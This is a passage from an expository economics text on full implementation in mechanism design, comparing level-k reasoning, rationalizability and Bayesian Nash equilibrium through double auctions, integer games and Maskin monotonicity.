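This function isn't Bayesian incentive compatible. A buyer with a value of 0.5 almost never trades under it, so her expected gain is 0. If she bid as though her value were 0.75, she would trade whenever $c\le\tfrac14$, at a price of $\tfrac5{12}+\tfrac c3$, and gain

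$$\int_0^{1/4}\Big(\frac12-\frac5{12}-\frac c3\Big)\,dc=\frac1{48}-\frac1{96}=\frac1{96}.$$

She doesn't do this, because she wrongly believes that the seller's asks are uniform between 0 and 1. She therefore expects to gain $\tfrac1{12}$ from her bid of $\tfrac13$ and only $\tfrac1{16}$ from a bid of $\tfrac12$. Level-1 sellers never ask less than $\tfrac13$, so her bid gains her nothing.

A level-2 buyer with the same value does anticipate the asks correctly. She bids $\tfrac49$, as a level-1 buyer with a value of $\tfrac23$ would, and gains $\tfrac1{72}$ on average against a level-1 seller. So the planner can implement this function only if she can rule out buyers who think one step further. The conflict extends beyond this auction because, for a wide class of solution concepts, uniqueness makes BIC necessary.

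### A mechanism with one outcome for every level

The planner can do better with a different mechanism. Suppose she asks both traders to report $v$ and $c$, and has them trade if the reported value exceeds the reported cost by more than $\tfrac14$, at a price of $\tfrac13(v+c)+\tfrac16$ computed from the reports. A buyer who thinks the seller's report is uniform, and who reports $\tfrac14+m$ with $m\ge0$, expects to gain

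$$\big(v-\tfrac14\big)m-\tfrac12m^2,$$

which is largest when $m=v-\tfrac14$, so that she reports her true value. If her value is $\tfrac14$ or less, she does best not to trade, and any report up to $\tfrac14$ achieves that. The same reasoning applies to the seller.

A level-1 buyer thinks the seller's report is uniformly distributed because that is the anchor. A level-2 buyer thinks the seller reports truthfully, apart from high-cost sellers whose exact report makes no difference. Since costs are also uniformly distributed, she faces the same problem as a level-1 buyer and solves it the same way. The argument repeats at every higher level, and all combinations of levels give the same outcome, even though buyers with low values and sellers with high costs have many possible strategies.

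This success depends on the solution concept. Suppose the buyer always reports 0 and the seller always reports 1. Neither can bring about a trade by changing only her own report, so these strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which nobody trades. The mechanism therefore satisfies uniqueness for level-k traders with uniform anchors but violates it under Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

### The case for one outcome at all levels

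De Clippel and colleagues define implementation so that $f$ must result from every combination of levels from 1 to $K$. Crawford doubts that planners should always require this.

Their main argument for requiring uniqueness is that the planner doesn't know how deeply people will reason. They cite experiments by Agranov and colleagues, in which subjects' depth of reasoning could change with what they expected of the other players. A mechanism designed for a single level may therefore give the wrong outcome if people reason at a different one.

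The evidence on levels gives little reason to rely on this. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that most experimental subjects are at levels 1 and 2. Crawford reads the evidence similarly, with perhaps some people at level 3 and few or none at level 0. In the 2016 version of their paper, de Clippel and colleagues call it rather implausible that everyone would be at level 1 or below. If the planner can rule out neither level 1 nor level 2, she must already account for all four rows of the table above.

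A wrong bet on bidders' levels can be expensive. De Clippel and colleagues point to an "exotic auction" that Crawford and three co-authors described in 2009. It guarantees the seller as much revenue as she likes if both bidders' levels are odd, and none otherwise. A seller who was confident of facing level-1 bidders would favor this auction, but she would earn nothing if one of them turned out to be level 2. Under the uniqueness requirement, the planner gets the prescribed outcome for every distribution of levels, so she doesn't have to estimate that distribution.

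De Clippel and colleagues also argue from fairness. A person's depth of reasoning affects how she plays but not what she wants, so they see no justification for letting it affect what she gets. In the double auction, a buyer with a value of 0.9 who meets a level-1 seller with a cost of 0.1 pays 0.500 if she is at level 1 and 0.556 if she is at level 2, even though she values the object the same in both cases.

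Crawford replies that there are few if any precedents for how to treat levels of reasoning. In standard screening models, where a planner offers different terms to draw out people's private information, economists seldom assume that all types must be treated equally. This is a fair answer to the second argument, since many mechanisms reward people for things they don't deserve credit for. It doesn't answer the first, because a planner willing to treat levels differently still needs to know which levels she is dealing with.

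The robustness doesn't extend to people who actually play the anchor. De Clippel and colleagues don't require the right outcome from them, and concede that such people would generally not produce it. Leaving them out fits the experimental estimates, but a planner worried about confused participants would want a stronger requirement.

For continuous functions, the level-k version of the requirement is robust to small errors in the planner's model of people's beliefs about types. *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2021) shows that if such a function is level-k implementable, the planner can choose a mechanism that also keeps the outcome close to the prescribed one when people's true types are close to those in her model. Requiring the same robustness under equilibrium rules out many more functions.

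### What a planner can gain by asking for less

Crawford's planner wants to maximize the traders' total expected surplus, which is the average of $v-c$ over all pairs, counting 0 for pairs who don't trade. Getting the same outcome at all levels helps this planner only if it increases that surplus.

When trade requires $v\ge c+d$, the probability of trade is $\tfrac12(1-d)^2$ and the expected surplus is $\tfrac16-\tfrac12d^2+\tfrac13d^3$. If every efficient trade took place ($d=0$), these would be 50 percent and 0.167. The actual mechanisms fall short:

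| Mechanism | Traders | Probability of trade | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | both level 1 | 12.5% | 0.083 |
| Double auction | one at each level | 22.2% | 0.123 |
| Double auction | both level 2 | 34.7% | 0.154 |
| Reported values, gap above $\tfrac14$ | any levels | 28.1% | 0.141 |
| Posted price of $\tfrac12$ | any levels | 25.0% | 0.125 |

(The third row assumes that level-2 traders who expect no trade follow the same formulas as the others. Crawford's preprint gives a surplus of $\tfrac1{24}$ for two level-1 traders, but the formula gives $\tfrac1{12}$.)

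If the planner can observe levels, she can choose a mechanism to suit them. For two level-2 traders, the plain double auction beats the mechanism that works at all levels, because each trader underestimates how far the other will compromise and so makes a generous offer. The plain double auction does badly for two level-1 traders, but Crawford suggests improving it by forbidding bids above $\tfrac34$ and asks below $\tfrac14$. If the traders' anchor is then uniform over the allowed bids and asks, the buyer bids $\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$ and the seller asks $\tfrac23c+\tfrac14$. They trade when $v\ge c+\tfrac14$, and their surplus rises from 0.083 to 0.141. This gain is speculative, because Crawford knows of no direct evidence that people's anchors shift in this way.

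Suppose the planner can't observe traders' levels but has a rough idea of how common each level is. If traders meet at random and half of them are at each level, the double auction yields an average surplus of about 0.121, against 0.141 for the mechanism with one outcome. In this example, then, insisting on uniqueness lowers average surplus only if at least about four traders in five are at level 2, and the experiments give the planner little reason to expect that.

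Crawford looks for direct mechanisms in which traders of every level find it best to report truthfully. When values are not uniform, a level-1 buyer still expects uniform reports from the seller, but a level-2 buyer expects truthful ones, so their forecasts differ. If the price or the chance of trade varies smoothly with a buyer's report, each buyer faces a trade-off, and buyers with different forecasts will usually choose different reports. Except for unusual distributions, the best mechanism that makes truthful reporting optimal at every level is a posted price, where the planner names a price and the two trade if both accept it. With nearly uniform values, the loss from using a posted price is small, as the last row of the table shows. Crawford argues that the loss can be significant if almost everyone is at one level, because the planner could have designed for that level and tolerated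 some failures.

If the planner can observe traders' levels, she can sometimes use their mistaken expectations to arrange more trade. Crawford computed the best truthful mechanisms for level-1 traders under a range of distributions. These mechanisms produced more trade than is possible with correct expectations when sellers underestimated how high buyers' values tended to be, and less when sellers overestimated them. In theory, every efficient trade is possible under some distributions, though the computations suggest that such cases are rare.

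The posted price results from requiring a truthful direct mechanism, and uniqueness alone does not require it. De Clippel and colleagues show this with a mechanism in which each agent reports a number between −1 and 1 as well as her type. The planner uses an agent's reported type only if her number is a whole-number multiple of every other agent's number. Otherwise, the planner replaces the reported type with a random draw from the true distribution of that agent's types.

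Suppose the anchor gives no single number positive probability. A level-1 agent then expects the planner to discard the others' reports and draw their types at random, while a level-2 agent expects the others to send 0 and report truthfully. Both therefore face the true distribution of the others' types. Each also expects her own report to count only if she sends 0, which is a multiple of every number. If $f$ is continuous and satisfies a slightly strict form of BIC, types are independent, and each agent's preferences depend only on her own type, then both send 0 and report either their true type or one that $f$ treats identically.

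The mechanism gives one outcome at every level without restricting the planner to a posted price. Its weak point is the anchor. De Clippel and colleagues admit that 0 may stand out enough for people to expect others to choose it instinctively, and a level-1 agent could then no longer rely on the random draws. They suggest replacing 0 with a less conspicuous set of numbers and want experiments to test how people respond.

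Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, instead lets the outcome depend on levels. Traders may report their level of reasoning along with their value or cost, and the price can vary with both. A planner who cares only that every efficient trade takes place, and not about the price, can then achieve this in settings where no mechanism could in Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This is possible because the planner accepts several prices for the same value and cost. If the planner insists on a single price for each pair, Kneeland finds that BIC is necessary again.

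## The nonemptiness requirement: at least one solution must exist

A mechanism with no solutions satisfies the uniqueness requirement for every social choice function. Suppose the planner tells Ines and Tom to name a whole number each, 0 or higher. Whoever names the higher number gets the object for free, and Ines gets it if they tie. Ines can always win by matching Tom's number, and Tom can always win by going one above hers, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium. The claim that every equilibrium gives the object to the buyer with the higher value is then vacuously true, and so is the claim that every equilibrium gives it to the buyer with the lower value, because there is no equilibrium that could be a counterexample to either.

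If Ines and Tom faced these rules, they would still name numbers, and one of them would get the object. The theory doesn't predict which one, so the planner has no reason to think she will get the outcome she wants. Full implementation therefore also requires the mechanism to have at least one solution, which is called the nonemptiness requirement.

Whether a definition has to state this separately depends on how it expresses uniqueness. The earlier form, $g\circ\sigma=f$ for every $\sigma\in\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$, holds automatically when $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ is empty. The condition

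$$\{g\circ\sigma:\sigma\in\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\}=\{f\}$$

fails in that case, because the left side is empty and the right side contains $f$. Maskin's condition for Nash implementation, $g(NE(\gamma,\theta))=F(\theta)$, builds in existence the same way, as long as $F(\theta)$ contains at least one outcome. Rubbini equates the set of induced functions with $f$ and also lists $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\neq\emptyset$ as a separate condition, which is redundant but harmless.

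### The higher number wins

Economists call the contest between Ines and Tom an integer game. Both want the object whether they value it at 40 or at 100, so each wants the best chance of winning.

Randomizing doesn't create an equilibrium. Whatever strategy Tom uses, Ines can win with a probability as close to 1 as she likes by naming a large enough number, so any best reply must win with probability 1. The same is true for Tom, and they can't both win with probability 1.

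The set of rationalizable messages is also empty. A number is a best reply only if the person naming it is certain to win with it, since otherwise some larger number gives a better chance. Tom can never win by naming 0, because Ines wins ties, so the first round of deletion removes his 0. Ines now knows that Tom will name at least 1, so the second round removes her 0. The third round removes Tom's 1, and the fourth removes Ines's 1. In general, round $2n+1$ removes Tom's number $n$, and round $2n+2$ removes Ines's. Every number is eventually removed, even though infinitely many remain after any given round.

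Level-k reasoning does give solutions if the anchor is that both people name 0. A level-1 Ines expects to win with any number, and a level-1 Tom expects to win with any number from 1 up. At higher levels, each can still top any definite number they expect the other to name. So the mechanism meets the nonemptiness requirement at every level, but it fails uniqueness, because Tom wins if Ines names 0 and he names 1, while Ines wins if she names 5 instead.

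A different anchor removes these solutions. Suppose each person expects the other to toss a coin until it lands tails and then name the number of heads. If Ines names $n$, she expects to win with probability

$$1-\frac{1}{2^{n+1}},$$

which rises with $n$ and never reaches 1. Every number is worse than the next one up, so she has no best reply. Tom has the same problem. There is no level-1 strategy for either of them, and consequently no level-2 strategy, since that would be a best reply to a level-1 strategy.

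Mechanisms that people use in practice can also lack best replies. Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2025), in *Rationalizable Incentives*, describe an auction in which the highest bidder pays her own bid and the auctioneer breaks ties at random. Suppose a bidder values the object at 1 and expects everyone else to bid ½. If she bids slightly more than ½, she wins and gains slightly less than ½, but she could always gain more by bidding a little closer to ½. If she bids exactly ½, she ties and might lose, so no bid is best. In the earlier auction with whole-number bids, Ines had a best reply to a bid of 40 because 41 was the lowest bid that beat it.

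### Which solutions have to exist

Definitions of full implementation differ in how much existence they demand:

| Condition | Source |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\neq\emptyset$ | Rubbini, April 2024 |
| $R(e)\neq\emptyset$ for every $e\in E(\gamma)$ | Rubbini, October 2023 |
| $C_i^*(t_i)\neq\emptyset$ for every agent and type | Kunimoto and colleagues |
| $S_i^k\neq\emptyset$ for every agent and every level $k$ from 1 to $K$ | de Clippel and colleagues |

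Kunimoto and colleagues require every type to have a rationalizable message. For rationalizability with finitely many types, this is equivalent to $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\neq\emptyset$, since a solution is a choice of one surviving message for each type. If one type has no surviving message, many other types can lose theirs too. An agent who thinks that type possible must form a belief about what it will send, but no such belief is allowed, so none of her own messages survive.

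Rubbini's 2023 condition requires a response to every expectation profile the planner allows. To see the difference, suppose Ines likes either tea or coffee, and Tom thinks each equally likely. Tom names one of the two drinks and doesn't care about the outcome. Ines can decline, in which case nothing happens, or she can name a positive whole number $n$, take a crate of the drink Tom named, and pay $1/n$. A crate of the drink she likes is worth 3 to her, and getting rid of a crate of the other drink costs her 1.

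If Ines thinks Tom will name her favourite with probability $r$, naming $n$ gives her an expected gain of

$$3r-(1-r)-\frac1n=4r-1-\frac1n.$$

This always increases with $n$, so no number is a best reply. Declining is a best reply if $r\le\tfrac14$. If $r>\tfrac14$, a large enough number beats declining, so she has no best reply.

Declining is therefore the only rationalizable message for either type of Ines, while Tom can name either drink. Solutions exist, and nothing happens in any of them, so the mechanism satisfies $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\neq\emptyset$ and implements "nothing happens" in rationalizable strategies. But rationalizability also allows Ines to expect Tom to name her favourite drink, and the mechanism fails the 2023 condition because she has no best response to that expectation.

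This stricter condition fits Rubbini's interpretation of $E(\gamma)$ better. If the planner gives positive probability to an expectation profile to which the agents have no response, she can't predict the outcome in that case. The 2024 condition can still hold despite such cases, as long as some other expectations lead to a solution. But it is more general because it applies to any solution set, including one not split into expectations and responses.

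The 2023 condition requires every allowed expectation profile to have a response, so it is vacuously true when $E(\gamma)$ is empty. Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows only expectations that could be correct, and the integer game has none. Rubbini's full definition still excludes the integer game because it also requires the set of induced functions to equal $f$. If a planner instead combined the 2023 condition with a "for every solution" version of uniqueness, the integer game would satisfy both requirements.

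De Clippel and colleagues require best replies to exist at every level up to $K$, because they may not exist in discontinuous mechanisms or when the message space is open. For example, if a mechanism pays somebody any amount she names strictly below 1, there is no largest amount she can name.

If they asked only for some solution to exist, a planner could get around incentive compatibility by leaving level-2 agents without a best reply. Take the double auction with uniform anchors, and suppose each trader also names a whole number, 0 or higher. The planner pays bonuses out of her own pocket:

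- If the other trader names 1, naming 0 earns a bonus of 1 and any other number earns nothing.
- If the other trader names 0, naming $z$ earns a bonus of $z/(z+1)$.
- If the other trader names 2 or more, there is no bonus.

Let the anchor be a uniform bid or ask together with the number 1. A level-1 trader then names 0 and bids or asks as she did without the bonuses. A level-2 trader expects the other trader to name 0 and always wants to name a larger number, so she has no best reply. With $K=2$, the only solution is the one for two level-1 traders. Both name 0, neither earns a bonus, and the outcome is the level-1 outcome of the ordinary double auction, which is not Bayesian incentive compatible.

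The planner has removed level-2 traders from the model rather than found a better way to handle them, although she still thinks she may face them. The condition used by de Clippel and colleagues and Rubbini's 2023 condition both exclude this mechanism. De Clippel and colleagues also use their condition in their proof that level-k implementation requires BIC, since the proof begins by choosing a level-2 best reply for each agent.

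### The objection to integer games

Theorists usually use an integer game as part of a larger mechanism. For example, a planner might ask everyone to name the state and a number, carry out the prescribed outcome if they agree on the state, and otherwise let the person with the highest number choose the outcome. If people who disagree want different outcomes, someone always wants to name a higher number, so disagreement can't be an equilibrium. The mechanism still has solutions where people agree, so it passes the nonemptiness requirement.

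The problem with an integer game is how it rules out unwanted profiles. We ordinarily rule out a profile by showing that someone has a better message to send, and we can work out what happens once she sends it. In an integer game, every improvement can itself be improved on, so the argument never arrives at any behaviour. Real people in that part of the mechanism would presumably stop at some number, but the planner has no theory of which.

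Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, showed how much a result can depend on this device, which he called "tail-chasing". One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do and sometimes does better. Jackson proved that a planner who expects only that agents avoid dominated strategies can implement any social choice rule, provided she may use any mechanism and preferences satisfy a basic condition.

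That result is suspiciously strong, given how little the planner assumes about behaviour. Jackson traced it to a part of the message space that rewards the agent who names the highest integer. Each strategy there can be dominated by one with a higher integer, which is itself dominated, so none of them remains. Once Jackson ruled out such mechanisms, the planner could implement only rules that meet a condition resembling incentive compatibility. For social choice functions, the condition is strategy-proofness, meaning that truth-telling is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism. Jackson suggested checking results for other solution concepts in the same way.

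One response is to use only finite mechanisms. With finitely many messages, an agent has a best reply to any belief, so best replies exist at every level of level-k reasoning. Iterated deletion also leaves every type with at least one message, because each type has a best reply to some belief about the remaining messages and the process stops after finitely many rounds. If there are also finitely many types and agents may randomize, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium exists.

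But a finite mechanism usually can't eliminate unwanted outcomes the way the integer game was meant to. The closest finite substitute is a modulo game, in which the sum of everyone's numbers determines the winner. In the simplest version, Ines and Tom each name 0 or 1, Ines wins if the sum is even, and Tom wins if it is odd. One of them always wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. But if each chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, each wins half the time and neither can do better by changing strategy. Every number is also rationalizable. A planner who attached this game to a mechanism would therefore succeed only if she could ignore randomization and assume that the players' expectations were correct.

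In *Rationalizable Incentives*, Kunimoto and colleagues instead require that best replies always exist, and they define two versions of this requirement. A mechanism has the best-response property if every type has a best reply to every mixed strategy profile of the others, and the weak best-response property if every type has a best reply to every pure strategy profile of the others.

The integer game satisfies the weak version. When Tom has two types and uses a pure strategy, he names at most two numbers, so Ines can choose one at least as high as both. The game fails the full version, as the coin-tossing strategy shows. A stochastic integer game fails both versions, because a higher number gives a better chance of choosing one's favourite outcome but no number makes it certain. The auction in which the winner pays her own bid also fails both if bids can be any amount.

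So the weak property is an odd test of realism, because a device that theorists have criticized for decades satisfies it and an ordinary auction does not. The full property at least excludes both kinds of integer game, and the auction can satisfy it if the auctioneer accepts only bids in whole cents up to some limit.

Even the full property doesn't guarantee a solution. Suppose Ines and Tom again name whole numbers from 0 up, but each wins a prize if his or her number is exactly one more than the other's. Every belief now has a best reply, even one spread over infinitely many numbers, because some number is the most likely and the best reply is one more than that. But nobody can win by naming 0. Once both know that, nobody can win by naming 1, and so on, so deletion again removes every number. Rationalizability therefore allows no expectations, and Rubbini's 2023 condition is again vacuously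 true.

For level-k reasoning, by contrast, the full property is enough. A level-1 agent has a best reply to the anchor, a level-2 agent has a best reply to that reply, and the planner needs only $K$ such steps. With the anchor at 0 in this game, level-1 players name 1, level-2 players name 2, and so on up to level $K$, so the sequence of replies does not need a limit.

### Why equilibrium is harder to guarantee

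Level-k reasoning starts from a given anchor and works upward, so a strategy never has to be a best reply to anything that depends on it. Under Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the planner needs one strategy profile in which every type of every agent best replies to that same profile. Such a profile may not exist even when every belief has a best reply, because best replies may cycle, as in the modulo game without randomization.

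Rationalizability lies between the two. It is also circular, because each surviving message must be a best reply to a belief about surviving messages. But this requirement applies to sets of messages, and each message can rely on a different belief. In the tea-and-coffee mechanism, Ines declines if she likes tea and expects Tom to name coffee, or if she likes coffee and expects him to name tea. Rationalizability permits both expectations.

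In an equilibrium, both types of Ines must expect the strategy that Tom actually uses. Suppose he names tea with probability $q$. If she likes tea, declining is a best reply only if $q\le\tfrac14$. If she likes coffee, declining is a best reply only if $1-q\le\tfrac14$, that is, $q\ge\tfrac34$. No value of $q$ satisfies both inequalities, and naming a number is never a best reply. The mechanism therefore has no Bayesian Nash equilibrium, even with randomization.

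In *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, Kunimoto and Saran (2020) found that nonemptiness accounts for the whole difference between the two solution concepts when the planner wants a mechanism that implements $f$ whatever people believe about one another's tastes and beliefs.

For this planner, uniqueness is equally demanding under rationalizability and equilibrium. Every equilibrium message is rationalizable. Conversely, if a message is rationalizable under one specification of people's beliefs about types, somebody with the same tastes sends it in equilibrium under another specification. An unwanted rationalizable outcome is therefore an unwanted equilibrium outcome under some specification. Existence is less demanding under rationalizability, because a mechanism may have rationalizable messages under every specification and still have no equilibrium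 under one of them. When Kunimoto and Saran restrict the planner to finite mechanisms, equilibria always exist, and the two kinds of robust implementation become equivalent.

Kunimoto and Saran also compare their nonemptiness condition with Bergemann and Morris's earlier one. Both conditions start from a belief an agent might have about the others' tastes. Bergemann and Morris require a single belief about the others' messages under which the agent has a best reply whatever her own tastes are. Kunimoto and Saran let her belief about messages vary with her tastes. The tea-and-coffee mechanism meets their condition because the two types of Ines can hold different beliefs about Tom's message. It fails Bergemann and Morris's condition because no single belief gives both types a best reply.

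The gap exists, but a planner can exploit it only with an infinite mechanism. Kunimoto and Saran mention the criticism that such mechanisms are impractical but use one anyway, as is usual in work seeking conditions that are both necessary and nearly sufficient. Their result is therefore better evidence about the limits of the theory than about what a planner could do with real people.

### Larger and smaller solution sets

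Suppose that in a mechanism $\gamma$, every solution under one concept is also a solution under another:

$$\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\subseteq\mathrm{Sol}^+(\gamma).$$

Enlarging the solution set from $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ to $\mathrm{Sol}^+(\gamma)$ makes nonemptiness easier to satisfy and uniqueness harder. Every profile in $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ is also in $\mathrm{Sol}^+(\gamma)$, so if the smaller set is nonempty, the larger one is too. If every profile in $\mathrm{Sol}^+(\gamma)$ yields $f$, then so does every profile in $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$, but the converse can fail because the larger set may contain additional profiles that yield something else.

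So if $\gamma$ implements $f$ under the larger solution set, it also implements $f$ under the smaller one, provided the smaller one isn't empty.

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every message that a type sends with positive probability is rationalizable for that type, even if the equilibrium involves randomization. If a mechanism implements $f$ in rationalizable strategies, every combination of these messages gives $f(t)$, so the equilibrium outcome is also $f(t)$. The mechanism therefore implements $f$ in Bayesian Nash equilibrium too, provided it has an equilibrium. The tea-and-coffee mechanism shows why this condition is necessary.

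Kunimoto and colleagues use the term double implementation for mechanisms that succeed under both Bayesian Nash equilibrium and rationalizability. Their definition requires that at least one equilibrium exist and that every combination of rationalizable messages give the prescribed outcome. Equilibrium messages are always rationalizable, so each requirement is stricter than it would be under the other concept. A planner with such a mechanism doesn't have to decide whether people will have correct expectations.

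The trade-off between existence and uniqueness depends on using $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\neq\emptyset$ as the nonemptiness requirement. Suppose the planner becomes more cautious and adds expectation profiles to $E(\gamma)$ without changing how people respond to them. The solution set can only grow, so if it was nonempty before, it still is. Under Rubbini's 2023 condition, however, each added expectation profile also needs a response, so greater caution makes both existence and uniqueness harder to satisfy, except in the vacuous case where $E(\gamma)$ was empty before the addition.

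No such relation holds between level-k reasoning and equilibrium, because neither solution set has to contain the other. For instance, the trading mechanism that requires a reported gap above ¼ gave one outcome at every level but also had an equilibrium in which nobody trades.

Kunimoto and colleagues also use the inclusion argument in reverse. They give a function that no mechanism implements in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and a mechanism that implements it in rationalizable strategies. If that mechanism had an equilibrium, all its equilibria would have to yield the function, so it would implement the function in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is impossible. They conclude that the mechanism has no equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies.

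## Removing unwanted solutions under Nash equilibrium and under rationalizability

The direct mechanism for Ines and Tom has an unwanted equilibrium in which she always reports 100 and he always reports 40. The planner can remove it by giving Tom a message that benefits him only when Ines misreports.

Let each buyer report 40, report 100 or object. If nobody objects, the planner applies $f$ to the reports. Otherwise:

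- If one buyer objects and the other reports 100, the objector gets the object for 70.
- If one objects and the other reports 40, nobody gets the object, and the planner pays the other buyer 1.
- If both object, a coin toss decides which of them gets the object for 70.

These are a buyer's average gains:

| Own value | Own message | Other reports 40 | Other reports 100 | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
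| 100 | report 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | report 40 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | object | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 40 | report 100 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 40 | report 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | object | 0 | −30 | −15 |

If Ines always reports 100, Tom gains 30 by objecting when his value is 100, so the old equilibrium no longer exists. If she tells the truth, objecting brings him only 15 on average, compared with 30 from telling the truth himself.

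Truth-telling is the only rationalizable solution. Reporting 40 is never a best reply for a buyer with value 100, because reporting 100 two-thirds of the time and objecting otherwise does better against each of the other buyer's messages (it yields 40, 10 and 5, while reporting 40 yields 30, 0 and 1). A buyer with value 40 therefore knows that the other will report 100 or object half the time, and reporting 40 is strictly best against both. Given that buyers with value 40 tell the truth, a buyer with value 100 expects 30 from telling the truth and at most 15 from objecting.

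A planner who adds objections also has to remove the solutions in which people use them. Without the payment of 1, for example, there would be a new unwanted equilibrium in which Ines always reports 100 and Tom objects whenever his value is 100.

### Maskin monotonicity

Whether a suitable objection exists depends on people's preferences and on $f$. With complete information, the condition follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose a mechanism implements $f$ in Nash equilibrium, and let $m$ be an equilibrium in state $\theta$, so that $g(m)=f(\theta)$. People could still send $m$ in another state $\theta'$, where the planner wants a different outcome. To keep $m$ from being an equilibrium there, some person $j$ must have a message $m_j'$ that leads to an outcome $y=g(m_j',m_{-j})$ she prefers to $f(\theta)$ in state $\theta'$. But she could also have sent $m_j'$ in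 state $\theta$, where $m$ is an equilibrium, so she can't prefer $y$ to $f(\theta)$ in that state.

Maskin monotonicity is the requirement that such a person and outcome exist. Whenever $f(\theta)\neq f(\theta')$, there must be some $j$ and $y$ with

$$u_j(f(\theta),\theta)\ge u_j(y,\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad u_j(y,\theta')>u_j(f(\theta),\theta').$$

Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, calls $j$ a whistle-blower and $y$ her blocking plan. The first inequality makes her objection credible, since she would have no reason to raise it if the others were truthful. The second gives her an incentive to raise it when they are not.

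The condition can fail. Suppose we add a state to the energy authority's choice for Alice and Bob that differs from state 1 only in that Alice ranks oil above gas. If the authority wants coal in the new state, no mechanism can implement its choices. Oil has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so every equilibrium that gives oil in state 1 is also an equilibrium in the new state.

### Maskin's three rules

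For three or more people, Maskin proved that monotonicity is sufficient if $f$ also satisfies no veto power, which means that $f$ chooses any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. The proof constructs a mechanism that works for all such functions. In the version of Maskin and Sjostrom, each of the $n$ people names an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to $n$. For a single function, the rules amount to this:

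1. If everyone names the same state $\theta$ together with $f(\theta)$, the outcome is $f(\theta)$.
2. If everyone except $j$ does so, the outcome is the one $j$ names, provided she likes it no better than $f(\theta)$ in state $\theta$. Otherwise it is $f(\theta)$.
3. In all other cases, the sum of the numbers picks out one person, and the outcome is the one that person names.

Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob and has the same ranking in both states. Score each person's best fuel 3, the next 2, then 1 and 0:

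| | Oil | Gas | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, state 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice, state 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob, state 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob, state 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol, both states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose the true state is 2, but everyone names state 1 and oil. Under rule 2, Alice can object and get coal or nuclear power instead, because in state 1 she prefers oil to both. Choosing nuclear power raises her payoff from 0 to 3, whereas in state 1 it would lower her payoff from 2 to 0. The rule doesn't allow her to choose gas, because if it did, she would object in state 1 as well.

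If everyone names state 2 and gas when the true state is 1, Alice has no reason to object, since gas is her favourite. Bob objects instead, because switching to nuclear power raises his payoff from 0 to 3. The authority cannot use Carol as a whistle-blower because her preferences are the same in every state.

Rule 3 deals with profiles in which people already disagree. Suppose the state is 2 and Alice has objected by naming nuclear power, while Bob and Carol still name state 1. Bob can trigger rule 3 by naming a different pair, and with the right number he gets oil. Carol can get coal the same way. Whenever rule 2 or 3 applies, at least two people could get their favourites this way. No two people share a favourite in this example, so somebody always wants to change what they announce. Where people do share a favourite, the no-veto-power condition ensures that the outcome they settle on is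 the prescribed one.

The argument assumes that people don't randomize, since rule 3 is a modulo game. It also assumes that the authority sticks to its rules, though Maskin and Sjostrom point out that it may not want to. When Alice objects, the authority learns that the state is 2 and would rather switch to gas than build a nuclear plant. But if Alice expects it to switch, she will object in state 1 too, because gas is her favourite there.

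### Why rationalizability needs a strict version

Under rationalizability, an objection must leave the whistle-blower strictly worse off when the others are truthful. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux, in *Rationalizable implementation*, proved that this strict Maskin monotonicity is necessary with complete information. It replaces the first inequality above with

$$u_j(f(\theta),\theta)> u_j(y,\theta).$$

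Suppose $j$ has a rationalizable message in state $\theta$. This message is a best reply to some belief about the others' rationalizable messages, and by uniqueness it gives her $f(\theta)$ for certain. If objecting gave her a different outcome that she liked equally well, objecting would also be a best reply to that belief. It would then be rationalizable, so uniqueness would fail.

Nash equilibrium tolerates indifference of this kind. Suppose Alice and Bob are going on a trip by train or bus. In the sun, Bob prefers the train and Alice doesn't mind. In the rain, Alice prefers the bus and Bob doesn't mind. The planner wants to please whoever cares, and uses this mechanism:

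| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | train | bus |
| **Bottom** | bus | train |

Alice chooses the row and Bob the column. In the sun, Bob can always switch to get the train, and Alice has no reason to switch, so the equilibria in pure strategies are the two pairs that give the train. In the rain, they are the two pairs that give the bus. (If Alice tosses a coin in the sun, Bob can do nothing about it, so this success too depends on ignoring randomization.)

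If expectations can be wrong, the mechanism fails. In the sun, Alice may choose Bottom while Bob expects Top and chooses Left, and they end up on the bus. No other mechanism would help, because strict monotonicity fails. In the sun, Alice considers no outcome worse than the train. Bob considers the bus worse, but he does not prefer it to the train in the rain.

### Functions under complete information

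Bergemann and colleagues also proved a converse. Strict monotonicity is sufficient if $f$ is responsive, meaning that it gives a different outcome in every state, and if it never gives anyone her worst outcome. They don't need no veto power. In one of Xiong's examples, three people agree on everything, with these utilities:

| | a | b | c | Prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 | 2 | 0 | a |
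| Second state | 0 | 1 | 2 | c |

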